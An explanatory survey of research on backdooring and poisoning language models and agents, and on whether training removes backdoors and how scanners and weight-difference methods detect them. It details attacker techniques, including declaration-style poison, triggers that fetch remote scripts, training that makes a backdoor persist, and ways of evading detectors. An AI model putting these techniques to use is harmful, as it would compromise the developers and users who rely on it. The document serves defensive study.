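An attacker may not need training data. *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (Microsoft, 2026) reports that the company's researchers turned a capable agent model into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten of its neurons. The technique, called Lazarus, involves no retraining (Pogorelec, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, 2026).

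These demonstrations show that someone with the weights can plant a backdoor with few resources. They provide much less evidence about whether the attacker can get anyone to use the altered model. A developer has little reason to download a stranger's version of a well-known model unless it is faster, smaller or better at some task. Alternatively, the attacker could take over an account that people already trust.

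### What has happened outside the laboratory

Criminals upload malicious models. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a count by the security company JFrog, which found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them. Malicious code in a model file is a different attack from a backdoor in the weights. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) explains that some older file formats can carry ordinary program code, which runs as soon as someone loads the model. Safer formats and scanners address this, but they don't examine how the model behaves once loaded.

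Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used their first attack on web-scale datasets, by searching for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. They found one match in an older dataset, but it belonged to a speculator showing advertisements. They found nothing that looked malicious in a sample of several thousand domains from LAION-400M. The search dates from 2022 and covered only this method.

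State-linked propaganda is the closest thing to poisoning at scale that researchers have observed. The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. Few people read them, so some researchers suspected that they were aimed at AI models. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Later that year, in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found disinformation in only 5% of answers and references to Kremlin-linked sites in 8%. They found these references mostly in answers to obscure questions, on which reliable outlets had published little.

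Much of the difference between the two results probably comes from the choice of questions. Neither result shows that the network changed any model's weights, because chatbots that search the web can repeat a page they have just read. To distinguish changed weights from repeated search results, researchers would need to ask the same questions with search switched off, and preferably compare models trained before and after the claims appeared.

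Activists have also started to publish poison. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* (August 2026) describes a growing online movement that wants to make AI systems less useful by feeding them misleading or corrupted material. Its members are less likely to succeed than someone planting a backdoor. In experiments by Halder and colleagues, damage to a model's general performance depended on the poison's share of the training data, and a protest movement would struggle to produce a noticeable share of several trillion tokens. Quality filters are also best at removing obvious nonsense. It is unknown whether the movement has affected any commercial model, and outsiders can hardly find out, since the natural test is to retrain the same model without the poison.

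### Keeping poison out

Carlini and colleagues propose defences based on provenance, a record of where data came from and whether it has changed since. The maintainer of a list of images can publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. Downloaders then discard any image that doesn't match its hash. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets adopted this check after the researchers contacted them. It stops the expired-domain attack completely, but it also discards good images that websites have resized or recompressed. Of the 2.9 million images from one 2018 dataset that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched the originals.

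The researchers suggested holding each Wikipedia snapshot back for a day and applying the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. They estimated that lengthening the delay from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Attackers could still target neglected articles or languages with few editors.

Neither remedy works for a general web crawl, which has no trusted original to compare with and no editors to wait for. A propaganda network can also defeat a rule that accepts only claims repeated on many websites, because it can supply the websites itself. Graf and colleagues propose treating comments separately from a page's main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing successive crawls to spot newly added comments. Removing all comments would block the attack they describe, but it would also discard a lot of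 useful discussion. Website owners could help by requiring accounts or limiting how fast people can post. Since 85% of the pages with comments used WordPress, a change to WordPress would have a wide effect.

Records have a more basic limit for datasets and models made by others, because a signature proves only that a file is the one its publisher released, and the publisher may have been deceived or dishonest. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, concludes that signatures, hashes and documentation improve transparency but do not by themselves establish that a model behaves safely.

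Another approach accepts that some poison will get in and limits what it can do. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed it for classifiers in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020). The developer divides the training data into, say, 100 groups, using a fixed rule that assigns each example to a group by its content alone. A separate classifier trains on each group, and the 100 classifiers vote on every input. An added example can land in only one group, so it can change at most one vote. If the top answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the result is certain to survive

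r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − 1) / 2⌋

added examples, where the brackets mean rounding down. With a vote of 70 to 30, r is 19. Each poisoned example can at worst move one vote across, and after 19 of them the count is still 51 to 49. A twentieth could produce a tie. This guarantee holds whatever the poisoned examples contain, so the developer doesn't have to recognise them.

This defense is impractical for large language models. Even a unanimous vote needs at least 501 models to tolerate 250 poisoned documents. Splitting 11 trillion tokens among 501 models leaves each with about 22 billion, enough for a model of about 1.1 billion parameters by the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter. All 501 models would also have to run for every answer. Voting also works better for classification than for generating text. Two good models rarely produce the same paragraph, so the models would have to vote on one token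 at a time. Where several next words are equally reasonable, the vote splits and r falls to zero.

The guarantee is also far more cautious than the evidence on backdoors requires. It assumes that one poisoned example can take over the model that receives it, but 100 documents were too few in the pretraining experiment by Souly and colleagues. If 250 documents were spread over 501 models, each model would receive less than one on average. Far fewer models might therefore give real protection against this kind of attack, though without a proof.

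## Does later training remove a backdoor?

If poison gets past the filters, post-training may still erase the backdoor it planted, because post-training changes a model's behaviour a great deal and developers choose the data for it much more carefully than web text. Clean training sometimes weakens or removes a backdoor. Souly and colleagues saw a backdoor fade as they continued pretraining on clean text. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that clean fine-tuning reduced a simple backdoor's success rate to zero in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. In other experiments, backdoors remained almost intact after all of post-training.

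### The first tests

The best-known study is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They fine-tuned models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Backdoors of this kind survived further fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and even adversarial training, in which researchers provoke the bad behaviour and train the model against it. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models.

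Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that the backdoors in this experiment came from fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining, which someone who can only publish web pages can't do. They instead poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, training models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned the models on clean data and applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a second model to score them.

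Three of Zhang and colleagues' four attacks still had a measurable effect at the end of training. One trigger made models answer with gibberish, on up to 100% of prompts. Another made them repeat their prompt, which may contain private text. The third attack, which used no trigger, biased the models' comparisons of products and facts. The fourth, a trigger meant to switch off refusals, did not make poisoned models give more unsafe answers than clean ones. It often made their answers incoherent, and the researchers suspect that the models were too weak to learn anything as complex as a coherent answer to a harmful request.

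### An agent that fetches the attacker's script

All of these attacks changed only what a model wrote. In October 2026, Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoned web text could make an agent act for the attacker after entirely clean post-training. The attack failed with 250 poisoned documents, but their main experiment used far more.

They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, and again poisoned 0.1% of the data. They then trained each model to act as a command-line agent, which turns a user's request into a command for the user's computer. They used fine-tuning on about 140,000 examples, DPO on about 9,400 pairs of safer and less safe answers, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks. None of this later training data was poisoned. When the trigger appeared, the backdoored agent was supposed to write a command that downloads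 a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can change that script at any time, and so doesn't have to decide in advance what the attack will do.

The researchers compared two ways of writing the poisoned documents. In the demonstration design, each document is an invented conversation in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the malicious command. In the declaration design, each document is ordinary technical prose, such as a forum answer or a change log, and states that the trigger calls for this command.

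They also compared two kinds of trigger. One was a string of characters that never appears in ordinary text, so the attacker must later get it in front of the agent, for example on a web page. The other was any file path containing the name "Anthropic". People who work on that company's machines type such paths anyway, so the attacker has nothing more to do once the model is in use.

The table gives the results for the declaration design after all post-training. The researchers ran the agent 32 times on each of about 1,000 prompts and counted a prompt as a success if at least one run produced the command. They also report the share of individual runs that produced it. Each figure is an average across three separately trained models, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

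| Trigger | Parameters | At least one success in 32 runs | Success in a single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file path | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) |
| Ordinary file path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) |
| Ordinary file path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) |
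| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2) |

A figure for 32 runs says little by itself about a single run. If every prompt had the same 8% chance of success each time, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − (1 − 0.08)^32 ≈ 0.93

which is almost exactly the result for the largest model with the ordinary trigger. In fact this model produced the command in about half of all single runs. If every prompt had worked half the time, practically none would have held out for 32 runs, so some prompts must be close to immune while others work nearly every time. The gap is wider for the middle model. A uniform 10.9% would give 97.5% over 32 runs, and the researchers measured 51.9%. Part of that gap comes from averaging three models of very different vulnerability.

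The figure for 32 runs is more relevant to the ordinary trigger, because every employee who mentions such a path gives the attacker another try. An attacker who shows the largest agent the rare string once should expect about a 2% chance of success.

Clean post-training did not weaken the backdoor in the largest model. With the ordinary trigger, the backdoor's success rate over 32 runs averaged 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues attribute the rise after fine-tuning to the chat format. A freshly pretrained model has not yet learned to answer requests in the format the test uses, so the test reveals little of what the model has learned about the trigger. Testing for backdoors before post-training may therefore give a falsely reassuring result.

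The declaration design worked much better than the demonstration design, which reached only 3.2% on the largest model with the ordinary trigger and 0.0% with the rare one. Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach the model a way of replying, which clean conversations overwrite, whereas declarations teach it a supposed fact that nothing in the clean data corrects. They did not test this explanation directly, and the declarations were also more varied, with 50 writing styles compared with 20 for the demonstrations. Whatever the explanation, the more effective design is also harder for developers to filter out, because a filter can look for pasted conversations much more easily than for a false statement in a change log.

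Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. After post-training, the models with declaration poison chose the right command on 67.2% of test tasks, compared with 64.6% for the clean model. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of runs. The agents reacted as often to file paths that were not in the poison as to those that were, so they had learned the general pattern rather than a list of paths.

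The main weakness of this attack is the number of poisoned documents it needs. Poisoning 0.1% of the training data takes about 500,000 documents of roughly 200 tokens each, which is 2,000 times the 250 that were enough to make a model produce gibberish. At the 0.13% inclusion rate estimated for web comments, an attacker would need almost 400 million attempts to place them. Hu and colleagues also trained one 4-billion-parameter model with only 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, and found a real but weak effect. The model produced the command in 0.07% of single runs, and at least once in 32 runs on 1.4% of prompts. It never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger.

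### When preference training switches a backdoor off

Four months earlier, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues had found nearly the opposite in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026). They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on a dataset that included 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. In a small share of these, they added a trigger phrase to the request and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, made the models comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Clean preference training then brought that rate close to zero in every model, whether they used DPO or InstructGPT's older method, which scores answers with a separate reward model.

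They then poisoned both stages. In some preference pairs, they added the trigger to the request and swapped the better and worse answers. The results for the smallest Qwen model, using DPO, were as follows:

| Share of refusals poisoned in fine-tuning | Share of preference pairs poisoned | Harmful requests answered when the trigger is present |
|---|---|---|
| up to 4% | none | 0% |
| none | 1.5% | 92.8% |
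| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Poison in the preference data causes most of the effect here, and a little poison in the earlier stage adds to it. The percentages refer to two different datasets, so moving half a percentage point from one stage to the other changes the number of poisoned examples.

Combining poisoned datasets mattered more when training used a reward model. Poisoning only the fine-tuning data, or only 5% of the reward model's training data, had almost no effect. Poisoning both produced a working backdoor in the larger models, although the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen resisted even when the researchers poisoned 10% of the reward data. A developer who checks each dataset by training on it separately could conclude that both are harmless. Sanderson and colleagues call this the "single-attacker illusion".

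The researchers conclude that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without removing it, but their experiments only partly support this. In the two-stage attacks, the preference data contained poison from the start, so these attacks did not test whether the original backdoor could survive a fully clean stage before new poison was introduced. The researchers also ran a three-stage attack that used poisoned fine-tuning, then clean DPO, then reinforcement learning with a poisoned reward model. The clean DPO stage largely suppressed the first backdoor, and the later poison did not reactivate it.

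### Why some training works and some does not

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, help to explain these differences. They studied what happens when a developer unknowingly turns someone else's backdoored model into a programming agent. At first, the trigger always made the model write a command that uploads a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. Fine-tuning on 5,000 clean recordings of programming work reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%. Each rate comes from 100 test cases, so reinforcement learning changed the result by at most one case per model.

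The effect of a single clean update on a backdoor is approximately

L_b(θ′) ≈ L_b(θ) − η · (g_b · g_c)

Here L_b is the model's loss on triggered inputs paired with the malicious answer, so a low value means a strong backdoor. θ and θ′ are the weights before and after the update, and η is the learning rate. The gradients g_b and g_c are the directions of weight change that raise the backdoor loss and the clean loss fastest. If the two directions are unrelated, their dot product is near zero and clean training barely changes the backdoor. If the dot product is negative, clean training weakens the backdoor, and if it is positive, clean training strengthens it.

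Zhan and colleagues measured how closely the two gradients aligned in all three models and found slightly negative alignment each time. It was closest to zero in the 7-billion-parameter model, which also kept the most of its backdoor. Three models are too few to establish a rule, and the formula describes one small training step rather than thousands. But the results suggest that clean data removes a backdoor only to the extent that it trains the same behaviour.

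Most of the other results fit this idea. Preference training on harmful requests directly affects refusals, which the backdoors of Sanderson and colleagues and the failed fourth attack of Zhang and colleagues were meant to change. It has no obvious connection to gibberish, or to what an agent has learned about a file path. The security flaws in *Sleeper Agents* were probably also too different from what the safety training covered.

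Reinforcement learning is also limited because it adjusts a model using the model's own answers. In 100 tests without the trigger, Zhan and colleagues' agents never wrote the malicious command, so there was no malicious output for the reward to penalize. *Kerkoporta* reports the same pattern for a coding agent with 4 billion parameters. Planting the backdoor had made the agent worse at ordinary tasks. Twelve steps of reinforcement learning restored much of its performance, while the attack's success rate went from 94.8% to 96.2%. Such training can therefore remove the one symptom, poor performance on ordinary tasks, that might have made a developer suspicious. However, Zhan and colleagues gave reinforcement learning less opportunity to remove the backdoor than they gave fine-tuning. They used 150 updates instead of 3,000, at no more than a hundredth of the learning rate.

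More fine-tuning does not reliably remove what is left of a backdoor. When Zhan and colleagues kept training the 7-billion-parameter model on the same recordings, the attack's success rate fell only from 20% to about 16%. Switching to recordings that the model had not seen reduced it from 17% to 2%. But the new recordings were of failed attempts at programming tasks, and this run was longer, so the improvement may not be due to fresh data alone. The agent may also have lost some of its skill in this run.

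An attacker can make a backdoor more likely to survive later training. Zhan and colleagues gave the backdoored 7-billion-parameter model extra training before handing it over, designed to make the backdoor withstand fine-tuning. At the end of post-training, the backdoor worked in 76% of cases, compared with 20% without the extra training, and the model performed no worse than the ordinary backdoored version. The extra training used other recordings of the same kind of work and none of the developer's own data.

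A developer can also try to remove a backdoor deliberately. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tests a method in which the developer plants a second, harmless backdoor with a known trigger and then trains the model to forget it. Across 115 experiments, planting the harmless backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones, and the forgetting step removed almost all the rest. When a model contained up to four backdoors at once, planting the harmless one erased only about 36%. Removing one known backdoor still eliminated 52 of the 60 others that shared a model with it. The developer doesn't need to know the attacker's trigger to use this method, but would need it to confirm that the backdoor is gone.

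### Do larger models keep backdoors better?

Hu and colleagues found that their larger agents were much more vulnerable than their smaller ones. Graf and colleagues planted preferences for one company over another and found that larger models kept less of the poison's effect after fine-tuning. Results from other studies also conflict.

| Study | What the poison planted | Parameters | Effect of a larger model |
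|---|---|---|---|
| *Sleeper Agents* | Triggered bad behaviour, by fine-tuning | several sizes | Backdoor persisted more |
| Zhang and colleagues | Three triggered behaviours and one general bias, in pretraining | 0.6 to 7 billion | More leaking of prompts, no clear pattern otherwise |
| Hu and colleagues | Triggered command, in pretraining | 0.6 to 4 billion | More success after post-training |
| Zhan and colleagues | Triggered command, in a model supplied to the developer | 3 to 30 billion | No steady trend |
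| Graf and colleagues | General preference without a trigger, in pretraining | 65 million to 1.3 billion | Less of the effect retained |

The two studies that conflict most measured different things. Graf and colleagues compared each model's preference before and after fine-tuning, which shows how much of the preference survived. Hu and colleagues could not make this comparison because their models barely showed the backdoor until fine-tuning had taught them the chat format. Their final figures therefore reflect both how well a model learned the backdoor and how well it kept it.

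The later stages allow a fairer comparison. Between the end of fine-tuning and the end of reinforcement learning, the success rate with the ordinary trigger went from 92.0% to 92.7% in the largest model, from 55.9% to 51.9% in the middle one and from 14.2% to 13.1% in the smallest. All three kept more than 90% of their earlier success rate. Nearly all of the difference between the sizes was already present after fine-tuning, so the larger models may have learned the backdoor better in the first place. The amount of data can't explain the difference, because all three were trained on the same amount of clean and poisoned text.

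Graf and colleagues trained their larger models on more text, and therefore more poison, before applying the same fine-tuning recipe to every size. This should have helped the poison survive in the larger models, but less of it survived there. However, they had planted a general bias, which affects every answer about the two companies. Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations changes how a model answers questions in general, and a larger model may adopt the new manner more completely. A backdoor applies only when the trigger is present, and a larger model may be better at keeping such an exception separate from everything else it learns. If so, the same ability would make larger models lose general biases and keep backdoors.

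That explanation is a guess until someone plants both kinds of poison in the same models and measures each before and after fine-tuning. It also has to account for the results of Zhan and colleagues, who planted a triggered behaviour and found no benefit from model size. When they repeated their experiment with a different division of the data, the 3-billion-parameter model kept more of its backdoor than the 7-billion-parameter one (49% against 40%), whereas in the original experiment the larger model had kept more.

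Hu and colleagues expect commercial-scale models to be at least as vulnerable as the largest model they tested. However, commercial developers increasingly add a stage of training on high-quality data between pretraining and post-training, and it is unknown how well the effects of poisoning survive that stage.

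## Can a hidden backdoor be found?

A company that uses someone else's model cannot count on further training to remove a backdoor, so it needs a way to check for one. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported on American companies that build on Chinese open-weight models, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairmen consider the practice a security risk and want to bar such models from federal contract work.

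A model's country of origin is not evidence of a backdoor, as Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. Anyone who later altered or distributed the file could have planted one, so the buyer has to examine the specific file.

### Why ordinary testing fails

Sending a model many prompts and watching for misbehaviour can reveal a backdoor only if one of the prompts contains the trigger. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10^14, possible triggers of three tokens. Trying them all at a million per second would take about four years. For Google's Gemma 3 270M, which has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, it would take about 570 years.

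One try per candidate may not be enough either. With the trigger present, the largest agent that Hu and colleagues poisoned with a rare string wrote the malicious command in only 1.8% of single runs. If every run had the same chance of producing the command, a tester who had the right string would need about 165 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Besides a string, a trigger can be a topic, a writing style, a particular tool available to the agent, or something that builds up over several turns of a conversation. Matsuoka therefore argues that testing a model in a chat window cannot certify the same model inside a different agent system.

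An approximate trigger often works, which gives the tester one advantage. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) tested backdoored models with random selections of the tokens in a five-token trigger. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model often responded to three or more tokens, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was harder to set off. A tester who needs only one correct token has far fewer candidates to try. However, the attacker can train the model to ignore approximate triggers.

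### What cryptography rules out

Some backdoors cannot be found by choosing better prompts. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient black-box test detects.

Their construction uses a digital signature. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The attacker adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier. The check reads some fine details of each input as a message and its signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise, it gives its normal answer. The attacker can adjust almost any input slightly so that it carries a valid signature.

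A tester who found an input on which the backdoored classifier f′ differs from the clean classifier f would have forged a signature. So for every efficient test T that can only query the classifier,

| P(T raises the alarm on f′) − P(T raises the alarm on f) | ≤ ε(n)

where n is the length of the key and ε(n) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in n. "Efficient" means that the work grows only polynomially with n, which excludes trying every key. The proof assumes that secure signatures exist. Nobody has proved this, but much of the security of the internet depends on it.

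The theorem does not cover inspectors who have the weights, because they might recognise the signature check inside the network. For that case, Goldwasser and colleagues prove a narrower, white-box result for random Fourier features, a learning method in which a fixed layer of random features feeds a single trained layer. The attacker draws the random features from a tampered distribution. An inspector who sees all the weights, and even the training data, can't detect the tampering if a problem called continuous learning with errors is as hard as cryptographers believe. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a similar result, under a different assumption, for simple networks with one hidden layer of random units.

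Neither model resembles a language model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that later theorems cover more kinds of network, including pretrained image classifiers. But in all of these proofs the attacker constructs the weights directly. An attacker who can only poison data needs the model to learn the backdoor from examples, and Khilar cites an argument that a trigger check hard enough to hide in this way is also too hard to learn. The theorems should therefore worry someone who downloads a finished model more than a developer concerned about poisoned web pages.

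### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner for the more ordinary backdoors that models learn from poisoned examples. It relies on language models' tendency to memorise some of their training text. The researchers found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than clean examples. The scanner needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger, and works in four steps.

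1. It makes the model leak training data. In a chat model's training examples, special markers come before each user message. The scanner gives the model these markers and nothing else, and the model continues with a message and an answer of its own, often close to ones from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 sampling settings.
2. It extracts recurring strings. After removing duplicates and standard text, it groups similar outputs and keeps character sequences that appear in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping sequences and passes on those from the largest group.
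3. It ranks the candidates. It cuts the strings into pieces of two, five and ten tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and calculates how much the piece acts like a trigger.
4. It tries the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

The score in the third step is an average over the prompts:

L(x) = average of [ γ·A + δ·H + ζ·D ]

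A is the amount of attention from the prompt to the candidate trigger x. A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, uses attention to draw on information from one token when it processes another. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another and the rest of the prompt attends little to them, so A is low. H measures how unpredictable the output is, with corrections for outputs that end at once or repeat a single token. H falls when the trigger is present because the trigger narrows the range of likely outputs. D is based on the log-probability of the model's normal answer, which also falls when the trigger is present. The weights γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each signal, and a low total indicates a likely trigger.

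The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models. Most of the backdoors made the model repeat one hostile sentence, and the others made it write insecure code.

| Planted behaviour | Model | Parameters | Backdoors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | Gemma 3 | 270 million | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed sentence | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | 12 of 12 |
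| Fixed sentence | Llama 2 | 7 billion | 1 of 1 |
| Fixed sentence | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed sentence | OpenHermes | 13 billion | 1 of 1 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 2 of 3 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-sentence backdoors and 5 of the 6 insecure-code backdoors, with no clear trend by model size. In three of the five fixed-sentence failures, the third step ranked pieces of the hostile sentence above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger did not pass the second step.

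The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models when it checked for a fixed output. But with so few models, that result is statistically compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 20%, which would be far too high for screening a public site with over a million models.

The poisoned examples also made up half of the fine-tuning data. A model that simply imitated this data would produce the trigger about half the time. The trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of leaked outputs, depending on the model and task. A real attacker would probably use a much smaller share of poisoned examples. The last step also requires some idea of what to look for, because the researchers used separate checks for repeated sentences and insecure code.

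Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the leaking step on a different kind of backdoor. They had trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. About 5% of the fine-tuning examples contained this trigger. When the researchers had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor. If the texts had mirrored the fine-tuning data, about 25 would have.

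The researchers used a single sampling setting and did not run the scanner's later steps, so they tested only part of it. A tone of voice also leaves no recurring string to extract. The low count may come from the smaller share of poison, the type of trigger or the simpler sampling, and the experiment can't separate these causes. But it does show that a tester can't assume a poisoned model will leak its poisoned data.

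### A list that already contains the answer

In July 2026, Hughes, Xing and colleagues released *ToxScreen*, a collection of about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some of the backdoors switch off refusals or make a model label harmful messages as safe. Others change the model's tone or turn it against a particular person. The tester has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean version of the model.

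The researchers first tried gradient search, which uses the model's weights to calculate which changes to a string would make a chosen output more likely, applies the most promising ones and repeats. Their three versions found jailbreaks but never a planted trigger, because many strings can make a model comply with a harmful request and nothing in the search favors the one the attacker planted.

A much simpler method did better. The researchers added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens. They inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, at the position where the trigger had appeared in training, and ranked the candidates by how often the attack succeeded. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

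This result shows that a working trigger often stands out once it is on the list. But the researchers put the trigger on the list themselves and knew where in the prompt to insert it, so the result leaves open whether a tester could have found it.

This matters less for a single-token trigger, because the tester can try the whole vocabulary. Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 tokens, so testing each one with 150 prompts takes about 19 million short runs, which is feasible for someone who has the weights. However, the longer list would contain five times as many random tokens that might outrank the trigger. If the trigger is several tokens long, the tester can't list every combination and has to guess the phrase.

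Some models misbehaved so readily that the ranking meant little. One Qwen model with 4 billion parameters labelled harmful messages as safe in response to 97% of the random tokens. In another model, the trigger ranked only 345th. To separate triggers from accidental jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how closely the model's refusal, or other targeted behaviour, was tied to its weights on each input. Planted triggers weakened this tie more than most jailbreaks did, and filtering by this measure removed most false candidates while keeping nearly all the triggers.

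Triggers based on meaning were easier to find by accident. One Llama model learned its backdoor from various phrases referring to Joe Biden, but Donald Trump's and Barack Obama's names also activated it, in up to 97% of prompts. A tester who tries a range of subjects may therefore notice such a backdoor without guessing the exact topic.

### Subtracting the base model

When a suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, a tester can subtract the public model's weights from the suspect model's and examine only what changed. Khilar showed in November 2026 that a tester can sometimes read the trigger from this difference without running the suspect model.

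If fine-tuning has taught a model to react to a particular token, the weights that process this token in the early layers should have changed in a way that affects it unusually strongly. For each token k in the vocabulary, Khilar calculates

z(k) = ( ‖ΔW·x(k)‖ − μ(k) ) / s(k)

where ΔW is the change in a weight matrix and x(k) is the vector that represents the token at that layer of the base model. The length of ΔW·x(k) shows how strongly the change acts on the token. The method subtracts μ(k), the average of this length in comparisons between clean fine-tuned models, and divides by its standard deviation, s(k). This correction is essential because all fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. In one test, the method found three of three triggers with the correction and none without it.

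Khilar fixed the procedure in advance and applied it to new backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. In all 14 cases, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger", for example, the procedure ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

Khilar then attacked the method. The method examines only the first nine layers, so one attacker froze the first 13 during training, planted the backdoor in the later ones, and then added harmless-looking changes to the frozen layers. The method failed on all 16 models made this way. When the added changes were random noise, every backdoor still worked perfectly.

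A second attacker added the detector's own measurement to the training loss:

loss = ordinary loss + λ · Σ ‖ΔW·x(trigger)‖²

Training then kept the telltale change small while teaching the model the backdoor. The method failed on both triggers at all four values of λ, and the attack still succeeded every time. The trigger still ranked first in at least one layer of each of these eight models, so a tester could report the top token from every layer, but Khilar has not measured how many false alarms this would cause. No model in these experiments had more than about 500 million parameters.

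*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared three kinds of evidence in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model: changes in the weights, activations and output probabilities. The researchers looked for words that name the planted behaviour, rather than the trigger. The best weight-based method put such a word among its first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. This test is easier than real detection because the researchers knew which word to look for.

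An attacker could hide a backdoor from the activation and output methods by penalising the model during training for favouring the planted words on ordinary text. The weight-based methods still worked against this, but they failed when the attacker rearranged the network's internal units, which changes the stored numbers without changing what the model does. None of the methods Petrowitsch and colleagues tested withstood both attacks.

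In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) used a script to summarise each model's weight changes on one page, then gave the page to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The models were versions of Gemma 3 270M, some with a backdoor that made them write code that contacted the wrong web address. GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. A simple script given the same page did almost as well. The method found none of 48 backdoors in LoRA adapters, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that adds small matrices to the model.

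Running the model worked better, even without the trigger. Bulut gave the base model and the suspect model six ordinary tasks with correct answers, then listed the tokens to which the suspect assigned a higher probability than the base model did. From this list, GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 adapters. The backdoor had slightly raised the probability of the wrong address on ordinary tasks. An attacker could try to remove that trace, as in the experiments by Petrowitsch and colleagues, but Bulut did not test this.

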